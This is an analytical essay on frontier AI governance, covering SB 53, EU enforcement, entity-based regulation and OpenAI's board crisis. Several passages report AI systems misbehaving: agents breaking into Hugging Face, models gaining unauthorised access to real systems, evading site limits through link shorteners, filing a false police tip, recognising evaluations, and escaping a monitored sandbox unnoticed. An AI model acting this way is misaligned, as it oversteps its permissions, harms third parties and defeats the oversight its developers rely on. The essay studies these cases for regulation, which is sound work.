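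Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance. It found only partial or vague alignment, called the law foundational but limited, and asked whether rules centred on disclosure could deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The scores concern the law's wording, so they don't show how well any developer is governed.

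Ten months later, California still had to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) discuss this choice, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. They describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. They consider the law a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

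Their diagnosis matters for governance because the "trust" half of the bargain is easier to set up. A company can publish an organisation chart quickly, but an official needs time, access and experience to find out whether it is accurate. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, which is a reason to read its support for company-designed practices with some care, though the report also calls for stronger outside checks.

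European regulators do much of their work with developers in private. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes these talks as the first choice, with formal powers available if they are not enough. A dialogue might persuade a company to appoint an independent risk executive sooner than a lawsuit would, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has worked.

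Staffing will limit how closely the Office can examine developers. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. By July 2026 the unit had 38, and 34 more worked on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official whom Soares quoted. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the Office. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

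In July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had signed the Code. To judge whether OpenAI's governance was at fault, an investigator would need to know who assessed the agent's risks, who approved its use, and whether anyone objected. The AI Office can ask, because the Code requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and provide that information on request.

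### If the same wording became a licence condition

The biggest change under licensing would be to shift the burden of proof from the state to the developer. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general must bring a civil action to recover a penalty for breaking the framework rules. If nobody kept minutes of the meeting where executives discussed a safety test, the state might struggle to prove its case. A licence applicant would have to satisfy the regulator, so missing minutes would count against the company. The EU is in between, because developers must be able to demonstrate compliance but can release their models before doing so.

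With a licence, the check would also come earlier. An Illinois auditor might report in December that the safety team had received test results late all year, by which time the company could have released several models. A regulator deciding on a licence could require a better reporting line before the first release. But the regulator might have only a plan to examine, particularly at a new company, where no one has yet used the whistleblower channel or challenged a senior executive. Only later inspections could show whether the plan worked, so a licensing law would still need something like Illinois's yearly audit.

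Failing to get a licence could cost a developer much more than a state penalty. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois or New York is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. If a tenth of the developer's revenue depended on releasing a new model, each day's delay in getting a licence would cost about $5.5 million, more than five times the state penalty. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to fix its governance quickly, but an equally strong reason to tell the regulator whatever it wanted to hear.

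The state wording would need a standard before a regulator could use it as a licence condition. If an applicant only had to describe its "internal governance practices", almost any description would earn a licence. If the practices had to "ensure" that staff followed the framework, the regulator would have to decide which practices were good enough.

The EU's allocation of jobs would be easier to turn into a licence condition. Before granting a licence, a regulator could check that the company has a risk executive who has a budget and does not also run product development. The culture indicators would be harder to use. Employees can answer an anonymous survey honestly when managers use it to find problems, but some would give the answers the company needed if a poor result could stop the launch on which their bonuses depended. A regulator might learn more by making the job structure a condition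 of the licence and using the surveys in later inspections.

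## Should the law assess the company at all, or only its models?

The EU Code requires a developer to decide which of its executives watches for severe risks, while Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the government test the developer's models but not assess its management. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for starting with the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a frontier AI law to apply to large developers as businesses, whichever models they are building and whatever people use those models for. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

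### Which companies the law would cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted sample wording for a statute. It would cover any developer whose spending on general-purpose AI with roughly human abilities or better exceeded $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or is planned to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could pick another amount, count only spending on computing power, or add a second test. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

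The sample wording has no revenue test, unlike the FRONTIER Act's rules for large developers. It would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell in the first year it planned to spend the money.

A developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group, and labour law has a similar test. They also expect such tricks to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

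One objection to regulating only the largest developers is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If many small developers could build models that help people make biological weapons, a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss most of those developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

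### Why thresholds for models age badly

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a question before answering. It did better when it used more computing power while answering, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

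Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers generate training data with models, restart runs that crash, and may one day release models that keep learning in use. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the compute used for each of these. If two states decided differently, a model could be subject to one state's law and exempt from the other's. Developers would also have a reason to count in whatever way kept them under the threshold.

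Lawmakers could instead define the threshold by a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would backfire, since a developer that never looked for the ability would never come under the law. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

A spending threshold will also become outdated, and spending is only a rough guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators would have to revise the threshold, but less often, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. Legislators with no technical training can also follow changes in a company's budget more easily than changes in how it trains models.

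### Which activities the law would cover

Some dangers come from how a developer runs its business or how its models work together, rather than from the features of any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish an internal safeguard against theft or sabotage. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, and testing them separately could miss this. For example, one might be a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, while a weaker model in the same company has that knowledge.

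Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. American law therefore regulates many banks as institutions and approves drugs one at a time. An AI model that millions of people use is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on the company's continued monitoring.

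A law that covers the company also avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. Between these regular reports, it might also have to report major decisions.

This kind of law does not have to require a licence. The duties could be as light as a few disclosures or as heavy as those in nuclear power, which include operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or hire independent safety auditors before its riskiest decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some disclosure is warranted but do not choose among the stricter options. They say it is not obvious how, if at all,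 to regulate governance procedures. None of their examples requires officials to judge a company's culture.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

AI models can cause serious harm before they are released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A regulator that examined only finished models would have examined them too late to prevent either incident. Testing Anthropic's models also would not have revealed the mistaken internet connection.

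Test results also go out of date quickly, because developers change their models almost weekly, as Ball noted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Evidence about how a developer's staff handled the last model may be more useful if the same people will build the next one.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence on this in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

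A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's figures bear more directly on behaviour. The company examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits and, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator relying on a test score would therefore not know how far to trust it. UK AISI has cited models' growing awareness of tests as one reason to interpret its own results cautiously.

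The institute's research also weakens an argument for relying on the company. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this work are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, the institute had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated test environment, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. Installing a monitor is therefore not enough to keep a developer's models supervised, because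 someone has to keep checking that the monitor still works.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a police site. The site's records showed that the tip had gone into spam and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

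Anthropic published its account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a web tool

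Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, but the Philadelphia police confirmed their case in a statement. Anthropic also said the incidents had minimal real-world impact, which fits the police account of the tip.

The delay is harder to explain. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, although news reports describe a delay of two months. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities complain that the company was slow to report the incident. A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), says the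 police called the delay in both detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An investigator would need to separate slow detection from slow reporting. If staff saw the tip in July and told nobody, the company needs a better reporting line, but if nobody saw it until October, the company needs to check its models' activity sooner.

The company's instructions to Claude were also incomplete. They barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms, according to the passage of Anthropic's report that Bot Mutiny quotes. A second person reviewing the instructions might have caught the gap before the test began. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

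Anthropic had also been slow to find a more serious incident. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material for the outside evaluation group METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

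The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would probably not have covered the false tip, which did not meet the bill's definition of a critical safety incident. For incidents the deadline does cover, the 72 hours start only when the developer learns the facts, so a company that never read its transcripts would never have to report anything. Developers would also need a deadline for reviewing their records.

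If officials counted every disclosed incident against a company's record, they would give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan found the same problem with capability thresholds. Officials could instead penalise late reviews and concealment.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls Anthropic added after the summer's incidents, including an automated classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The alert is useful only if that person has the time to investigate and the authority to stop further tests.

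### Objections to judging the organisation

Nobody has a reliable measure of culture. The US nuclear regulator has declined to monitor values, and the EU's culture indicators are only examples. If a regulator refused a developer a licence because of its culture, the developer could fairly ask what to change, and the regulator might struggle to answer. This is a good reason to keep culture out of the licensing decision, but the law can still require a particular executive to review test records every week, because an inspector can check whether the review happened without measuring anyone's attitude.

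A company can also comply only on paper. Inspectors could make this harder by tracing past test results through the company, and by putting a harmless fake incident into the test records and timing how long it takes to reach the responsible executive. Such checks cost much more than reading a policy, so a regulator could do them for only a few developers. Model tests are also open to superficial compliance, because a model might pass by recognising the test.

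Organisational criteria also give officials discretion. The Center for AI Policy's reputation factor drew the objection that officials could refuse a company that had annoyed them. Limiting officials to documented breaches would reduce this risk. Model-only rules would still leave officials some discretion, since somebody has to choose the tests and pass marks. The objection is strong against reputation, which is harder to check than a test result, but much weaker against a duty to keep records.

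In his private governance paper, Ball agrees that rules should apply to firms, including their research practices and internal processes, but doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. The competing private certifiers in his voluntary scheme could probably change their testing methods faster than an agency could amend a regulation. If one certifier's approach failed, the others would still be using different ones. He also thinks an intermediary could help developers share safety research without breaking antitrust law.

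But the scheme's protection against legal claims over customers' misuse would be of little use for a model that a developer used only internally, because no customers could misuse it. Internal use is one of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan say rules on models may miss. A reckless developer could also decline to join the scheme. Legislators could address both problems by making a few duties compulsory and letting private bodies update the methods for checking compliance. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would work roughly this way for the largest developers.

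### Which criteria hold up best

The strongest organisational criteria require a particular person or team to do something specific and leave a record of it. The table lists the five criteria that the objections weaken least.

| Criterion | What an inspector could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An executive with the power to stop a training run or release | Written powers, and past decisions to stop or continue | The executive may never dare to use the power |
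| Deadlines for reviewing test records and reporting incidents | The time between an incident, its discovery and each report | The company may define "incident" too narrowly |
| Protection for model weights and secret algorithms | Access logs, and the results of attempted break-ins | Attackers may improve faster than the standard |
| A protected channel for staff concerns | The company's response to each report, and the later careers of those who made them | An empty channel may mean that staff are afraid |
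| Access to records and staff for outside examiners | Requests that the company refused or delayed | Examiners may not know what to ask for |

A rule that an executive must receive safety results is easier to enforce than a requirement for a good safety culture. Suppose a company must tell its head of safety within 48 hours of finding evidence that a model has escaped its test environment. If the message arrives after nine days, the regulator can prove the breach from the timestamps on the evidence and the message. The company knew the rule in advance and knows what to fix, and an engineer who finds such evidence knows whom to tell. If the regulator accused the company of caring too little about safety, each side could find an expert to support it, and a court would have no obvious way to decide between them.

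A regulator testing whether executives are competent and honest can check their qualifications and any past findings of misconduct, but would need much more judgement to predict how they will behave under commercial pressure. The test would be easier to defend if the law listed the facts that could disqualify someone.

A drawback of specific duties is that a company can send the head of safety every result on time and still ignore what that person says. Evidence about culture can help inspectors find such cases, even if it cannot be the basis for a licensing decision. If a staff survey shows that testers are afraid to object, inspectors could examine the company's last five launches and interview the people who tested those models. They would then penalise the company only for breaching a specific duty, for example by reporting late or retaliating against a tester.

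## How would each proposal have handled OpenAI's governance crisis?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. Six months later, leading safety researchers left, and journalists found that the company's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising it. OpenAI makes a good test case because much of this is public, including the board's statement, a summary of a law firm's review and the accounts of people who left. Other developers may have had similar disputes in private.

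### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November the board announced that Altman would leave because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as chairman the same day and quit in protest (Fortune, 2023).

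The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, said he regretted his part. Of the four directors who remained after the removal, only Adam D'Angelo served on the new board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to OpenAI's account of Altman's return.

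The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which supported each side on some points:

- The old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons.
- A breakdown in trust had caused the removal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.
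- The directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that trust had broken down with both Altman and Brockman, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The board gave Altman back his seat, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

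Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. Taylor replied that the review had settled the matter. But her account and WilmerHale's finding on product safety can both be true. Directors may have no complaint about any particular product and still be unable to oversee safety, because they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. That would matter to a regulator even if all the company's models had passed their tests.

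### The departures and exit agreements of May 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people, resigned in mid-May 2024. The company dissolved their team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do, and he and Brockman publicly defended its safety record.

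The same week, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to disparage OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, the clause should not have existed, and he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

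The new hotline could not have solved this problem because it was for current OpenAI employees. Former employees are often the best witnesses to a company's culture, since a manager can no longer sack them, but OpenAI's exit agreements gave them a financial reason to keep quiet.

### What a regulator could have learned and done

This section assumes that each proposal was law throughout this period and required OpenAI to hold a licence. A regulator that looked only at test results would have had no reason to act, because none of these events involved a model failing a test.

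The senators' 2023 framework would have required OpenAI to report adverse incidents, but it does not define the term. A boardroom dispute that harmed no users probably would not have qualified, so the oversight body would have learned about the dismissal from the news. If OpenAI had been applying for a licence at the time, auditors could have asked to see the board's papers.

The regulator's best argument would have been that a licensee must maintain a risk management programme. In November 2023, a mass resignation could have left almost nobody to run OpenAI's. In May 2024, the regulator could have asked who was continuing Leike's work, and with how much computing power. OpenAI could have answered that other teams had taken over, and the framework has no standard for judging whether that was enough. The framework also does not explicitly give the regulator power to suspend a licence.

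OpenAI's own 2023 proposal would have brought the crisis to a regulator only when the company wanted to create a model more capable than those already shown to be safe. The regulator would have received a risk assessment. An outside assessor might also have examined the company's governance, and could have asked directors whether management answered their questions truthfully. But the proposal offered this governance review as an option, and did not suggest what should happen to the licence if the directors said no.

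Altman had also told senators in May 2023 that they could take comfort from the nonprofit's control of the company. Six months later the nonprofit's board used its most important power by firing him, and most of its members then lost their seats. A regulator that had relied on that assurance when granting a licence would have needed to reassess it.

Microsoft preferred to license mainly the deployment of models, and the timing of OpenAI's releases shows a weakness in that approach. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, 11 days before the board dismissed Altman, and launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure. If both models had needed a licence, officials would have decided on each just before learning the facts that might have worried them. Unless the licence let them reopen a decision, they could not have asked about either crisis until OpenAI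 applied to license its next model.

Anderljung and colleagues' regime would have given officials better sources inside the company. Its legal protection for whistleblowers could have let a researcher tell the regulator that the safety team lacked computing power. A former employee could have done the same, but only if the protection overrode their exit agreement. The regulator could also have inspected OpenAI's offices and its register of safety incidents, although a chief executive's lack of candour with directors would not normally appear there.

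The licence would still have depended on security, record-keeping and risk assessment. After May 2024, officials could have refused to permit a new training run if the remaining staff had produced a poor risk assessment. They could hardly have refused because of the dispute over Altman, since the paper would penalise a company for past conduct only if it had committed very serious violations.

The Responsible Advanced AI Act is the only proposal under which OpenAI could clearly have been denied a permit because of Altman's dealings with the board. To train its next system, OpenAI would have submitted a plan for who would receive which information during training. The judges could have asked why they should trust that plan when the previous board could not trust the chief executive. They would also have scored the company's reputation and its willingness to keep its promises.

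The score would have depended heavily on when the judges met:

- **December 2023:** They would have had the old board's one-sentence accusation, with no examples, and a new board that had just taken Altman back.
- **April 2024:** They would also have had WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require his removal, and the new board's promises of reform.
- **June 2024:** They would have had Leike's complaint, the exit agreements and Toner's account as well.

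Even with all of this, two panels might reasonably have disagreed about whether the dismissal proved that OpenAI's board was willing to act or the reversal proved that it had no real power. The promise of computing power would have been firmer evidence, because the judges could have compared it with the company's records of what the team received. If OpenAI had fallen short, they could have approved the permit on condition that it set aside a stated amount of computing power for safety research. This condition would have dealt with the problem Leike described without requiring anyone to decide whether Altman was honest.

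Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also license releases, so it would have the same timing problem as Microsoft's deployment licence. If the outside verifiers that Hashim and colleagues describe could look beyond test results, they could have interviewed the departing researchers and reported what they said. The regulator could then have withheld approval from the next model. But if the law concerned only the model's dangers, OpenAI could have argued that a dispute among directors was irrelevant.

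Schiff wants independent monitors inside AI companies. A monitor at OpenAI might already have known how safety information reached the board when the directors lost patience. But the monitor would have needed access to board papers, because one who sat with the engineers might never have seen what Altman told the directors.

### The proposals compared

The table compares each proposal with the six-point checklist. "General" means that the proposal mentions a subject but does not give enough detail for a developer to know what to do. "Unknown" means that the answer is unclear from the published summaries of the MONITOR Act.

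| Proposal | Responsible people | Board and reporting lines | Risk programme and resources | Internal checks | Speaking up and incident learning | Record and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' framework (2023) | Silent | Silent | General | Silent | General | Silent |
| OpenAI's comment (2023) | Silent | General | General | General | Silent | Silent |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Silent | Silent | Specific | General | General | General |
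| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | General | Left to the regulator |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The second column matters most for November 2023, and no entry in it is "specific". A simple rule could have required management to give directors every safety assessment in writing before a release. The board could then have pointed to a missing or false document instead of making a broad accusation about candour, and a regulator could have checked the accusation without taking sides.

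The fifth column matters more for the events of May 2024. A ban on exit agreements that stop former employees from talking to a regulator would have been easy to write and enforce, because an official can read the company's standard agreement.

### The conditions that two attorneys general obtained

Officials eventually set terms for OpenAI's governance without a licensing law. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could intervene because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

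OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from both offices. The nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of conditions. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee a central role:

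- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the attorney general must receive a copy.
- Its chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board. The first was Zico Kolter.
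- The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors receive.
- When company directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

Other conditions require a majority of the company's directors, and everyone on its audit and risk committee, to be independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to the mission. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, and pay the reasonable cost of any experts the state hires to review the change.

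The memorandum is more specific about boards than any of the proposals in the table. An inspector could check whether Kolter sat on the wrong board, whether the company sent him its papers and whether the approval contract existed. If the parties disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

The conditions would have helped less in November 2023 than they first appear to. The committee's chair receives whatever the company's directors receive, so a chief executive who misled the directors would also mislead the chair. The old board already had the power to remove Altman, and lost because employees sided with him. The memorandum does not mention whistleblowers, exit agreements or computing power for safety research, so it does not deal with the problems of May 2024 either.

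The officials also had aims besides safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety. The officials had unusual leverage because OpenAI had begun as a charity and wanted to restructure, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a legal fight with the two offices. A developer founded as an ordinary company would not have needed to make such a deal. A licensing law would give officials a similar opportunity to negotiate with every developer it covered, and again at each renewal.

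Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

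### OpenAI's position in December 2026

The nonprofit had a year to find a second director who would not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, since only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now separate from the company's board. The other nine also sit on the board of the company they supervise, though this doesn't prove that they put investors first.

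California, meanwhile, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office had followed up with a subpoena by early October. The state has since sued both the nonprofit and the company under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and withheld details from investigators. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are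 true.

The state does not need a way to measure culture to win this case, because it can prove what OpenAI did with test logs, company policies and dates, and use culture to explain what happened. The case comes after the harm, whereas the safety committee could in principle have acted earlier, because it oversees both the development and the release of OpenAI's models. But the memorandum's clearest power is to halt a release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

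Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had separately accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. To prove a breach, the state would only have to show that OpenAI promised the assessments and did not publish them.

In November 2026 OpenAI also began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for talking to employees, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors could hear the kind of complaint that Leike made only after he had resigned. The pilot is OpenAI's own programme, but a licence could require the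 company to keep the assessors.

Altman is still chief executive. None of the proposals in the table has become law.
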